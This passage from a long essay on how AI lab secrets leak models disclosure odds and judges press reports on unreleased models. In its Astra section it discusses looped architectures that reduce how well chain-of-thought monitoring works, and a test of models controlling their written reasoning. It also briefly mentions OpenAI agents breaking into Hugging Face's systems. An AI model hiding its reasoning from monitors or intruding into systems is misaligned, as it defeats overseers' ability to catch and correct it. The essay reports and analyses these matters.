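The effect may be larger or smaller in AI research. AI researchers can read a new paper within hours and discuss it in a group chat with people on other continents, so for published work they may need meetings less than a machinist did in 1910. For secrets, meetings could well matter more than they did then, because someone who wouldn't put a training method in a message might still describe it to a friend in person.

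AI also differs in speed. DeepSeek released its reasoning model four months after OpenAI's, while the manufacturers Mansfield surveyed typically took 12 to 18 months to find out what a rival had decided to develop. If AI secrets spread that slowly, competitors would learn most of them only after the product was out and they could study it directly. The secrets would also have lost value by then, because algorithms improve so fast. But Mansfield did his survey before email was common, and his figure may not apply to people who share a house.

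As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often secrets pass between AI labs or how long they take. The evidence on San Francisco still consists of people's own accounts. A researcher could sensibly start with Mansfield's question, asking people at each lab when they first knew that a rival was working on a particular method and how they found out, then comparing their answers with the date the rival first mentioned it publicly. Respondents could answer without admitting to any leaks of their own. Some would name a paper or a new colleague as their source, and the share who named a friend would be the first real estimate of how much conversation contributes.

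## Estimating the chance that a shared secret gets out

About a dozen people at Lab A knew that saving the hardest mathematics for last had rescued the training run. Mara was one of them, and any of the others could also have told someone outside the lab. The chance that at least one person talks grows with the size of the group and with time. The calculation is simple, but it depends on how often a researcher discloses a secret, which nobody knows.

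### From one person to a whole team

Suppose each person who knows a secret has the same small probability p of disclosing it to an outsider in any month. That person keeps quiet for the month with probability 1 − p. If N people know the secret and act independently, the chance that they all keep quiet for t months is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N × t times. The chance that at least one of them talks is therefore

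1 − (1 − p)^(N × t) ≈ 1 − e^(−p × N × t)

where e is about 2.718. The product p × N × t is the average number of disclosures to expect. If 50 people know the secret, p is 0.1% and t is 12 months, that comes to 0.6. The chance that nobody talks is e^(−0.6), or about 55%, which leaves a 45% chance that somebody does.

The table gives the chance of at least one disclosure within 12 months. The rates are invented.

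| Monthly rate for each person | One person would slip about once in | 12 people know | 50 people know | 2,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 8,300 years | 0.1% | 0.6% | 21% |
| 0.01% | 830 years | 1% | 6% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 83 years | 13% | 45% | Nearly certain |
| 1% | 8 years | 76% | Nearly certain | Nearly certain |

Someone who slips once in 83 years on average would probably seem discreet for a whole career, but a team of 50 such people has almost an even chance of letting the secret out within a year.

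### Thousands of people or dozens

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness contrasts the thousands of people who have access with the dozens who need the details. At a rate of 0.01%, the formula gives a 91% chance of a disclosure with 2,000 people and a 6% chance with 50. Making each of the 2,000 people 40 times more discreet would have the same effect, but it is hard to see how a lab could do that.

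The thousands of people Aschenbrenner mentions worked at several labs, so 2,000 is probably too many for any one secret. If 2,000 people know the direction but only 50 know the settings, the estimated chance of a leak is 91% for the direction and 6% for the settings.

A smaller group doesn't always make a secret safe. If each person has a 0.1% chance of disclosing it each month, 2,000 people would make about 24 disclosures a year and 1,000 would make about 12, so at least one is nearly certain either way and the smaller group only delays it. The chance of a disclosure reaches 50% after about 0.69 ÷ (p × N) months, where p is each person's monthly chance of disclosing the secret and N is the number of people who know it. That is ten days for 2,000 people, three weeks for 1,000 and 14 months for 50. Fourteen months may be long enough for a training method that rivals will have worked out by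 then anyway.

### What exposed conspiracies suggest about the rate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated such a rate from three real scandals. He wanted to know whether conspiracies as large as some theories require, such as a faked moon landing, could stay secret. He assumed that each scandal had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out, and calculated p from that.

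| Scandal | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

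The highest estimate of the leak rate is about 60 times the lowest. Grimes used the lowest so that the calculation would favor the conspirators. At that rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure.

His estimates convert to monthly rates of about 0.00003% to 0.002%, so the highest is a fifth of the 0.01% in the example above. At these rates, the chance that at least one of 2,000 people discloses the secret within a year is between about 0.8% and 39%. But Grimes was estimating how often someone exposes a whole scandal to the public. He wouldn't have counted a remark to a friend over dinner that went no further, so his rates are probably much too low for informal leakage.

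His formula also differs slightly from the one above. He used 1 − (1 − p)^N as the number of exposures to expect each year, which can never exceed 1, however many people are involved. For a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak, he calculated a 95% chance of exposure within 3.7 years. Using p × N instead gives 1.8 years. For groups the size of an AI lab, the two formulas give almost the same answer at rates as low as the lowest he used.

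### The correction and the criticisms

Three days after the paper appeared, nmrqip (2016) posted a comment on the journal's website, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointing out an error. When Grimes assumed that conspirators gradually die off, his estimated chance of exposure rose to 38% after 29 years and then fell. That is impossible, because the chance that a secret has already come out can't go down. He had multiplied the rate at the end of the period by the length of the period, as if the group had been its final size throughout. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) added up the rate over time instead. His main results didn't change because they assumed a group of constant size.

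The same mistake would be easy to make at an AI lab, where the number of people who know a secret usually grows. Suppose 10 people know a method in the first month and 10 more learn it every month, so 120 know it by the twelfth. Multiplying 120 by 12 gives 1,440 person-months, but adding up the months gives only 780. At a rate of 0.1% per person per month, the chance of a disclosure is then 54%, not 76%. Anyone who leaves the lab should still be counted, because they still know the method.

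Another reader in the discussion objected that three cases couldn't support a general value of p when one gave an estimate more than 50 times higher than the other two. The paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

The fullest criticism is Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022). He points out that Grimes could study only conspiracies that had been exposed, and nobody knows how many haven't been. This would make his estimate of p too high. Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his other choices more than made up for it. For example, he counted everyone at the NSA as knowing about PRISM, which lowers p. If only 300 of the 30,000 knew, p would be 100 times higher.

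Hagen also objects that Grimes counted the Tuskegee study only from 1947, when doctors had penicillin and withheld it, although they had been deceiving the men since 1932. Counting all 40 years would reduce that estimate from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million. This change matters much less than the uncertainty about how many people knew.

His most useful objection for judging AI leaks is that a disclosure often changes nothing. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to huge amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress got involved, but little happened until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. A leaked training method is different because a rival doesn't have to persuade the public that it is real. An engineer who hears about one can test it, if her lab thinks the rumour is worth the computing time.

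In response to the objection that only a few insiders need to know, Grimes (2021) argued in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* that a small group couldn't sustain a scientific fraud for long, because scientists check one another's claims. That is reasonable for a hoax, but a lab that keeps a training method to itself hasn't made a claim for outsiders to check. Estimates for AI secrets should therefore use the number of people who actually know.

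### After the first disclosure

Hagen remarks that a secret told to a friend or relative "may just stop there". In 1964 Daley and Kendall proposed a mathematical model of how a rumour spreads and dies out. *The Maki-Thompson model with random awareness* (2025) describes its rules. *Ignorants* haven't heard the rumour, *spreaders* are passing it on, and *stiflers* know it but have stopped passing it on. When a spreader meets an ignorant, the ignorant becomes a spreader. When two spreaders meet, both become stiflers, since neither has any news for the other. A spreader who meets a stifler also becomes a stifler. The rumour dies out when no spreaders remain.

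Maki and Thompson simplified this in 1973 so that when two spreaders meet, only the one who started the conversation stops spreading the rumour. *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour* (2020) gives the best-known result for their version, which is that about 20.3% of people in a large population never hear the rumour.

That figure comes from counting conversations. Suppose 797 people in a group of 1,000 eventually hear the rumour. Telling them all takes about 797 conversations, and each person stops spreading it after one further conversation with somebody who already knew. That makes 1,594 conversations, each with a random member of the group. The chance that none of them reaches a particular person is e^(−1.594), or 20.3%, which matches the 203 people who never heard. If people need two failed attempts before they lose interest, the same calculation shows that only about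 6% never hear the rumour.

Most people who hear a secret are probably less eager to repeat it. *Limit theorems for a general stochastic rumour model* (2010) allows for this by letting some people become stiflers as soon as they hear the secret, so they never repeat it. If only one in ten people who hear it becomes a spreader, then by the counting argument about 82% of the group never hears it.

Even that should not reassure Lab A much, because a rumour that never reaches most people can still reach a rival, and one listener at Lab B may be enough. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 people are engineers at Lab B. If each has an 82% chance of missing the rumour, the chance that all 20 miss it is only about 2%.

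But the model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, whereas researchers talk mostly to their friends. *Stochastic rumors on random trees* (2021) applies Maki and Thompson's rules to branching networks, where people talk only to their direct contacts. Suppose everyone has three contacts and picks one at random for each conversation. Someone who has just heard the rumour has two contacts left to tell, and stops as soon as she picks somebody who already knows. On average she tells fewer than one new person (8/9), so the rumour eventually dies out however large the network is. With four contacts each, the average is about 1.2, and the rumour can keep going. A secret may therefore stay within a small circle of friends and spread much further once it reaches someone who knows a lot of people.

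A rumour also loses detail as it spreads. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each retelling has a 90% chance of preserving Mara's general point about the order of the text, but only a 50% chance of preserving her exact figure of 6%. After four retellings, the general point has about a 66% chance of surviving and the exact figure has about a 6% chance. The last listener also can't ask Mara questions, which is the kind of help Collins's laser builders needed. A screenshot of a message, however, loses no detail when people forward it.

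### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The formula treats disclosures as independent, but they often happen together. If one engineer at a party starts describing the team's work, two colleagues beside her may join in. With 50 people and a rate of 0.1%, the formula gives an average of 0.6 disclosures a year and a 45% chance of at least one. If disclosures always came in threes, there would be an average of 0.2 such occasions a year, and the chance of at least one would fall to 18%. Bad news at a company can also make many employees more talkative in the same month. For a given average rate, such clustering makes the formula's answer too high.

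People also differ greatly in how much they talk. Suppose 48 members of the team each have a 0.01% chance of leaking the secret each month, and the other two each have a 2.26% chance. The average is still 0.1%, so the chance that the secret gets out within a year is still about 45%. Removing 25 of the careful people would reduce it only to 43%, but removing the two talkers would reduce it to about 6%. Shrinking a team makes the secret much safer only if the people removed are at least as likely to talk as the average member, and a lab usually can't tell in advance who the talkers are.

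The largest gap is between a disclosure and a useful disclosure. Mara told three people, and none of them could use what she said. If only one disclosure in ten reaches somebody at a rival lab who understands it, the rate of useful disclosures is p ÷ 10. With p at 0.1%, the chance of at least one useful disclosure in a year is 6% for 50 people and 91% for 2,000. A secret shared with a large group is therefore likely to get out even if most disclosures are useless.

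### Why nobody has measured p

The expected number of disclosures is the product of group size, time and p, so a tenfold change in any of them has the same effect. But p is by far the hardest to guess. A lab can estimate from its own records how many people know a secret, perhaps to within a factor of two or three. Guesses about p could easily differ by a factor of a thousand, which for a team of 50 would change the estimated chance of a leak from 0.6% to near certainty.

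p is hard to measure because both the speaker and the listener have good reason to hide a disclosure. It also varies with the secret. The steel managers Schrader studied were more guarded with information that mattered to their firms, so a rate measured from ordinary shop talk might be far too high for a lab's best training method.

A survey would have trouble measuring low disclosure rates even if everyone answered honestly. Suppose 1,000 researchers each know one important secret and truthfully report that they disclosed nothing in the past year. That is 12,000 person-months without a disclosure, which would make a monthly rate above about 0.025% per person unlikely. At that rate, a secret known to 2,000 people would still be almost certain to get out within a year. Having respondents toss coins to disguise their individual answers would make low rates even harder to measure, because the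 number of heads among 1,000 tosses typically varies by about 16, enough to hide a few real disclosures.

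## Judging press reports about unreleased AI projects

If Mara had talked to a reporter instead of her housemates, an article might have appeared a week later: "Lab A has found a way to rescue failing training runs, according to a person with knowledge of the work." Press leaks are the best-documented kind of informal leakage because anyone can compare the article with the model Lab A eventually releases, while nobody can check what she said at dinner. They also reach every rival on the same morning, which settles the third part of the four-part test. It is harder to tell whether the article contained anything a rival could use, and whether any rival used it.

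### Five questions for the reader

1. What exactly did the article disclose? Most articles surround one or two new facts with background and other people's reactions. The sentence about Lab A has one new fact, that some method works, which is the lowest of the five grades of detail.
2. How close was the source? "A person with knowledge of the work" could be the engineer who ran the training or a friend who heard about it on Sunday. An internal document is better evidence of what a lab planned, but labs change their plans. Ten outlets that repeat one article still have only one source between them.
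3. What did the lab say? A denial covers only the words in it. A lab that denies a launch date hasn't denied the model.
4. What did later events confirm? Each claim needs its own check, because an article can be right about a project and wrong about its purpose or its date.
5. How much could a rival build from it? Anything the rival could already have read in a paper doesn't count.

The table applies these questions to six press reports or groups of reports, and to two occasions in 2026 when Anthropic accidentally exposed its own material.

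| Case | What came out | How close the source was | What the lab said | What later events confirmed | What a rival could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's "no moat" memo, May 2023 | A researcher's argument that free models were catching up | The document itself | The head of Google DeepMind called it real but disagreed with it | That it was genuine | Very little |
| GPT-4's design, June–July 2023 | The type of model, its size, training data and cost | Unnamed sources | OpenAI never confirmed it | The size, loosely | A list of ingredients and some settings |
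| OpenAI's Q*, November 2023 | A project that could do school mathematics | Unnamed people | Its chief executive called it an "unfortunate leak" | That OpenAI was working on reasoning | A general direction |
| OpenAI's Strawberry, July–August 2024 | A reasoning project, a similar published method, likely timing | An internal document and unnamed people | A general remark about research | o1, in September 2024 | A direction, a hint of the method, timing |
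| OpenAI's Orion, August–November 2024 | The next large model, a launch date, disappointing results | Unnamed people | Its chief executive called the launch report "fake news" | GPT-4.5, in February 2025 | Timing and a warning |
| OpenAI's Astra, September 2026 | The use of a published technique in a flagship model | One unnamed person | Its chief scientist called the reporting "confused" | That OpenAI used the technique to a limited extent | A reason to try it at scale |
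| Anthropic's Mythos draft, spring 2026 | A model's name, relative size and claimed abilities | Anthropic's own draft | It put the exposure down to human error | The model | A direction and timing |
| Anthropic's Claude Code, spring 2026 | The source code of a programming tool | The code itself | It apparently sent takedown notices | That it was genuine | Working code, but no training method |

### A memo and a set of numbers

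In May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". A moat, in business, is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. SemiAnalysis said an anonymous person had shared the document on a public chat server. In it, a Google researcher argued that volunteers were improving freely available models faster and more cheaply than Google could. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, later said the memo was real and that he disagreed with its conclusions.

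The memo embarrassed Google, but a rival could hardly have built anything from it, because the techniques it discussed were mostly public. The rival did learn that at least one Google researcher doubted the company's strategy. The researcher also doubted that secrecy could work, since colleagues kept leaving for other companies and taking what they knew with them.

The reports on GPT-4 contained much more detail. George Hotz described the model on a podcast in June 2023 as a mixture of experts. In July, SemiAnalysis reported that it had about 1.8 trillion parameters in 120 layers, was trained on about 13 trillion tokens of text, and cost roughly $63 million to train. OpenAI has never confirmed these figures. In a March 2024 speech, Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which supplies OpenAI's chips, put the size of OpenAI's best model at about 1.8 trillion parameters. He may have learned this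 from OpenAI, or he may have repeated the figure already in circulation.

The two accounts roughly agree on the total number of parameters but not on the design. Hotz described eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, which makes 1.76 trillion. SemiAnalysis described sixteen experts of about 111 billion each, which makes 1.78 trillion before the parts that all the experts share. An engineer who wanted to copy GPT-4 would need to know which design was right, but someone who only wanted to know how much computing OpenAI had used would not.

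### Q*, Strawberry and Orion

Reuters reported on an OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023, days after the company's board dismissed and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to unnamed sources, Q* had solved mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild, and several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. Reuters hadn't seen the letter, and The Verge then reported that the board never received one. Altman told The Verge that he had no particular comment on "that unfortunate leak", which suggests that some of the story was true, but not which part.

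The only new technical fact in the reports about OpenAI's Q* was that a model had learned some school mathematics, which people at OpenAI thought mattered a great deal. Outsiders tried to work out the method from the name. Nathan Lambert guessed within days that OpenAI was searching through a tree of possible reasoning steps and using a second model to score each step. DeepSeek later trained its reasoning model successfully without tree search or step scoring. A rival that had committed its computing power to the popular guesses about Q* might well have lost time.

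The reports on Strawberry were better evidence. In July 2024 Reuters described an internal document about the project, formerly known as Q*, which would let OpenAI's models reason and do research online by themselves. One source compared it to STaR, a method that Stanford researchers had published in 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning for many problems and is then trained on the attempts that reached the right answer. When OpenAI released o1 that September, it said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to think before answering. It didn't publish the details, so outsiders can't tell how much o1 owes to STaR. But a reader who looked up the STaR paper would have been much closer to DeepSeek's recipe of rewarding right answers than someone who knew only the name Q*. At its release, o1 couldn't do the online research that Reuters had described.

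A press report can be partly right even when the company denies it. In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch a model called Orion by December. Altman replied, "fake news out of control". OpenAI did not launch it by December, but in February 2025 Altman announced GPT-4.5 and said it was the model OpenAI had called Orion internally. So the model was real, but either the reported date was wrong or OpenAI changed it.

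In November 2024 the technology news site The Information had reported that Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on its predecessor. This could have been more useful to a rival than the launch date, since a lab planning its own giant model would want to know that a competitor's had disappointed. *OpenAI's winning streak falters with reported failure of 'Arrakis' project* (Meyer, 2023) relayed an earlier story of the same kind from The Information, which reported that OpenAI had abandoned a project called Arrakis in 2023. But as with PPO and its lambda setting, a rival needs to know why something failed before deciding to avoid it.

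### The Astra report and Pachocki's reply

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an innovative technique had improved the model but would also make Astra and similar models reveal less of their thinking. The reporter, Amir Efrati, attributed this to "a person with knowledge of Astra's development", according to the passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the dispute.

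The technique is called *recurrent depth* or *looped transformer*. An ordinary model sends each piece of text through its layers once before it writes the next piece, while a looped model sends it through some of those layers several times. Companies monitor the steps that reasoning models write out, called the *chain of thought*, for signs that a model is doing something it shouldn't. Looping matters for safety because whatever a model works out during the extra loops leaves no text to read. Looped models may also need much less computing. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, mentions studies in which they matched ordinary models with 50% to 90% less.

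Efrati's article was more cautious than the reaction to it. He wrote that the limitation wasn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an analysis published the next day, he also mentioned that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought readable. But Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, wrote that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", though he noted that the details weren't public.

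Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded about four hours after the article appeared. He wrote that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting harder for reasons that didn't depend on the architecture.

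He didn't identify any false sentence in the article. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar cómo* (2026) points out that he didn't deny the technique either. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping, which in effect confirms that it used some. Efrati replied to critics that Astra's chain of thought could be monitored, as his article had said, and that the story was about what would happen as such techniques spread.

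An article could start the race that worried Pachocki without giving rivals any technical help. Suppose Lab B has avoided hidden reasoning because it believes that other labs are avoiding it too. If its managers read a story, true or false, that OpenAI has given up on readable reasoning, they may decide that restraint is pointless. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, told Pachocki about a related concern that a denial couldn't remove, which was that other labs might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

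The safety documentation OpenAI published at Astra's release confirmed part of the worry. Monitoring the chain of thought was substantially less effective for Astra than for earlier models. In one test, OpenAI instructed its models to control how they wrote their reasoning. For chains of thought of about a thousand tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time and the previous model 16.1%. A model that can do this may be better at hiding things from a monitor.

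The cause is still in dispute. OpenAI attributes the decline mainly to greater intelligence and says the new architecture contributed little. Raschka has also argued that the excitement about looping was overblown. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that OpenAI believes its explanation, but says the decline is too large for past trends to explain and still considers the architecture a possible cause. The article was right about the technique and about Astra being harder to monitor, but nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the technique made monitoring harder.

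### What the reply added

Pachocki's reply contained a technical fact that the article apparently didn't. Combined with the unconfirmed figure of 120 layers for GPT-4, "within a factor of two" puts Astra's depth at somewhere between 60 and 240 layers, counting a layer again each time the model reuses it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra loops three or four times, on the assumption that its own stack is somewhat shallower than GPT-4's but at least half as deep. The arithmetic for the upper end of the range is short:

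240 ÷ 80 layers = 3 loops, and 240 ÷ 60 layers = 4 loops

This inference could easily be wrong. Astra may be far below the upper end, and Kahn describes the technique as covering only a portion of the model, which would allow more loops for the same total depth. Still, it shows that readers can learn more from a 2023 leak and a 2026 official correction together than from either alone. A lab that responds to a story has to consider what its response will reveal when combined with what has already been published.

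Greenblatt wasn't satisfied with the reply. He wrote that it was consistent with OpenAI keeping a setting low for now that it could easily raise later. OpenAI could only have answered him by disclosing more.

### How the story changed as it travelled

Infobae attributed Greenblatt's remark about the worst development for AI safety to Pachocki. Its readers would have been told that OpenAI's chief scientist had condemned the technique, and in the next paragraph that he thought the reporting was confused. Within two weeks, Wallstreetcn's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* told Chinese readers that, according to The Information, the design would hide part or even all of the model's reasoning, which is much stronger than Efrati's wording. It also said Pachocki replied after the model's release, but he had posted his reply before it.

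Mint's opinion piece *Caution* presented the technique as a deliberate choice by Altman to put a commercial edge ahead of safety, then cited OpenAI's admission that Astra was harder to monitor. Both facts had support by then, but a reader could easily conclude that one explained the other.

Anyone judging a report should find the original article, or at least a long quotation from it. A lab that wants to know what its rivals have learned should do the same, since the rivals' engineers may have read a worse version.

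### Two exposures in which nobody talked

Anthropic exposed its own secrets twice in the spring of 2026. The blogger thezvi recounts in *AI #162* how a misconfigured content management system left internal material open to outsiders, including plans for an exclusive event with the chief executive and a draft announcement of a new model called Mythos. The draft described Mythos as larger and more expensive than Opus, then the company's top model, with much higher scores in programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic attributed the exposure to human error.

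No source had chosen which facts in the draft announcement to pass on, so the usual doubts about a source's closeness to the project and motive for talking don't arise. But a draft announcement is advertising, and its claims about the model needed the same checks as any other advertisement's. A rival learned from it that Anthropic had built a bigger model, that the model was expensive to run, and roughly when to expect it. The policy analyst Peter Wildeford inferred that Anthropic had probably enlarged the first stage of training and kept the later stages much the same. If he was right, Anthropic was going in a direction that everybody in the industry already knew about.

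The same week, the full source code of Claude Code leaked. Claude Code is a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run software on a user's computer. The code shows exactly how Anthropic built the program around its models, so a competitor making a similar tool could read it without needing anyone to explain it. It doesn't include the model weights or show how Anthropic trains its models.

According to *Without standing in the record*, a podcast that seems to describe this leak, developers rebuilt the program in Python and Rust before Anthropic's takedown notices reached them. It also says the notices targeted some of Anthropic's own copies. The podcast is a weak source, but its account is plausible because people can copy code exactly, without having to interpret it.

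These accidents are a useful comparison because they show what a complete disclosure looks like. None of the six press cases gave a rival anything close to the Claude Code files. The accidents don't count as informal leakage, though, because no one passed the information to anyone else in conversation, online or through a reporter.

### Why people talk to reporters

In *The Government/Press Connection* (1984), Stephen Hess listed six reasons Washington officials leak to the press: to feel important, to earn a favour from the reporter, to promote or block a policy, to settle a grudge, to test the reaction to a proposal, or to expose a wrong. Most of these also apply at AI labs, where people have a few financial motives as well.

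Dissent is the most visible motive. A researcher who has lost an argument inside the lab may hope that publicity will reopen it. Efrati wrote that the technique in Astra had caused concern inside OpenAI, so his source may have been someone who was worried, but someone who approved of the technique could have told him the same thing. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI investigated and dismissed three safety researchers after the article, and they deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

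Believing that the public should know is similar to dissent, but someone can believe it without having lost an internal argument. An engineer might support her employer's decision and still think people outside the company should have a chance to object.

Rivalry between companies or within one can motivate leaks. Word that a competitor's large model has disappointed helps anyone raising money against that competitor, and a team whose project lost its computing budget to Orion would have had reason to mention Orion's results. Leaks can also help with recruitment, because researchers learn from a story about a breakthrough where the interesting work is. Such a story can also raise the market value of the people it credits, who may be its sources.

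Investors are another audience for these reports. In late August 2024, *The Information* reported that OpenAI was preparing to launch Strawberry and had demonstrated it to national security officials. The same week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was in talks to raise money at a valuation of more than $100 billion. Reporters look harder at a company when it is raising money, so the timing doesn't show that anyone planted the story.

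Readers can rarely identify a source's motive, but they can ask how each plausible motive would distort the source's account. An executive who wants investors and a researcher who wants regulation both have reason to make a model sound powerful. If a reporter's two sources are people like these, their agreement that the model is powerful is weak evidence. They have less reason to distort a dull detail such as the number of layers, so their agreement about that is stronger evidence.

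### Briefings that look like leaks

A company sometimes tells a reporter about a project on the condition that the article doesn't name the speaker. Readers then see "a person familiar with the matter", as they would with a real leak. In *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), which is about the American government, the legal scholar David Pozen calls such authorised disclosures "plants" and the large grey area between plants and leaks "pleaks". If a senior researcher tells a reporter about a project knowing that her boss won't mind, her disclosure falls in the grey area.

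An AI lab can gain a lot from planting a story about an unreleased project. It gets credit for being ahead without publishing a method, and it can drop the project later without having broken a promise. In August 2024, while rumours about OpenAI's Strawberry project were circulating, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a photograph of strawberries growing in his garden. OpenAI may have regretted the original leak, but Altman was happy to encourage the speculation.

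A few signs suggest that the lab itself briefed the reporter. The article flatters the lab, describes the project's benefits and timing but not its method, and appears shortly before a launch or a funding round. Several outlets may run the same story on the same day. These signs are not conclusive, because an enthusiastic employee talking without permission would lead to much the same article. OpenAI probably did not plant the reports on Arrakis and on Orion's weak results, since it had little to gain from them.

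A briefing isn't a press leak in the sense used here, because the speaker had permission and the reporter received only what the company had decided to share. Counting planted stories as leaks makes a lab look more careless than it is and its secrets look easier to get than they are.

### Usable method, or direction and timing

The GPT-4 figures came closest to a usable method. They gave the type of model, the number of experts and the amount of text, from which a rival could have worked out roughly what to buy and how to divide it up. They left out most of what OpenAI had learned about keeping such a large training run stable. The comparison of Strawberry with STaR was a shorter hint, but it pointed to a paper that describes a complete method. The reports about Q* and Orion indicated the direction and timing of OpenAI's work.

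Astra is harder to classify because the technique was already public. Researchers had described it in 2018 in a design called the Universal Transformer. Efrati compared OpenAI's approach to a 2025 paper whose 3.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32 loops in training. About two months before the article, Raschka had written about Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small Chinese model that runs the same 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44. The Information itself reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had discussed the technique, according to a TechCrunch story relayed by Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*.

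Rivals lacked evidence that looping was worthwhile in a very large model. The largest looped model in the published research had 20 billion parameters and used only two loops. Earlier work had generally found that, for the same amount of computing, adding parameters worked better than adding loops. The news that OpenAI had put the technique in its flagship model was therefore of some use to a team undecided about trying it, even though it was only the lowest grade of detail.

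Working out the rest would have taken a lot of effort. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes how the small Lithuanian company, prompted by a research paper, tried in October 2026 to add loops to two finished models without retraining them. The company tested 34 configurations of one model and dozens of the other, and found no real improvement in either. OpenAI presumably trained Astra to use its loops, so the experiment doesn't test OpenAI's method, but it does show how little a team gains from knowing only to run some layers again.

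### Whether any rival acted on a report

The best candidate is GLM-5.4, a looped transformer that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 23 November 2026, 83 days after the Astra article. Sina's *Loop大爆发！中国团队打响AI架构翻身仗* (2026) presents the two models as part of one surge of interest in looping. According to kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, GLM-5.4 runs a block of 28 layers twice. Z.ai had found that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones given the same amount of computing, so it adapted its existing 750-billion-parameter model, GLM-5. In a trial on a 30-billion-parameter model, this approach brought a clear improvement and added about 10% to the training cost.

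The dates don't show whether the article prompted the project. Twelve weeks might be enough to adapt a model that a company already has, but Z.ai could have started from any of the published papers, and the finding about training from scratch suggests a series of experiments that may have begun well before September. The published quotations from the article don't mention adapting a finished model, so that part probably came from Z.ai's own work. The date of the trial on the smaller model would help show whether the project began before the article.

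A similar resemblance followed the GPT-4 reports. In December 2023 the French company Mistral released Mixtral, a mixture of eight experts that uses two for each token. Hotz had said that GPT-4 had eight experts, but eight is a fairly natural choice because AI servers usually hold eight chips. Years earlier, Google researchers had also published models that used two experts at a time.

In February 2024, DeepSeek published the training algorithm it later used for R1. That was less than three months after the Q* reports, which gave no method, and five months before Reuters mentioned STaR in its story on Strawberry. DeepSeek's researchers may have read both stories and felt encouraged, but the published record doesn't show that they did anything differently as a result.

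The only documented use of exposed material in these cases is the rebuilding of Claude Code, and the podcast mentions developers without connecting them to a rival lab. But an executive who reads that a competitor will launch in the autumn may bring forward her own launch, and she would have no reason to announce why.

### Whether such reporting serves the public

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the Astra article on principle, without confirming or denying its claims. He argued that publishing technical methods speeds up the spread of advanced capabilities. He wanted publications to debate intensely whether to publish them, and to do so only if the public interest was extraordinary.

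The Astra report arguably meets that standard. Investigators had relied on chains of thought that summer to find out how OpenAI's agents came to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so a design that could eventually hide such reasoning matters to people outside AI development. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to assess and report how well their models could be monitored. Within hours of the article, Pachocki had given a public figure for Astra's depth. The technique had already been published, so rivals learned little about it from the report.

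But the public would have learned about the decline in monitoring two days later anyway, from OpenAI's own documentation. The article added only the architecture, which OpenAI says had little to do with the decline. It also briefly left some well-informed people believing something worse than the truth. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, for instance, called the news very bad, then wrote after Pachocki's reply that the design was less bad than he had assumed.

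The GPT-4 figures look weaker by Achiam's standard. They gave rivals more useful information and revealed no comparable danger, though they helped outsiders estimate the cost of training a leading model. The Q* story would have been very important if the letter to the board was as Reuters' sources described it, but readers could not check whether it was.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, compared the argument over Astra to a public quarrel about a company's finances in a world without auditors. He wanted independent experts to examine the labs' designs and tell the government and the public what they thought. On 10 September, Redwood Research (2026) proposed that AI companies regularly publish externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice already has developers send an assessment of this kind to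 the AI Office. That could inform a regulator without informing competitors, but the public wouldn't see it either.

Labs would have to trust the people doing the checking. That autumn, Anthropic agreed to give staff of the evaluation group METR access much like an employee's, but it excluded information about model architectures because it thought this was too likely to leak.

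## Setting company rules on what staff may say

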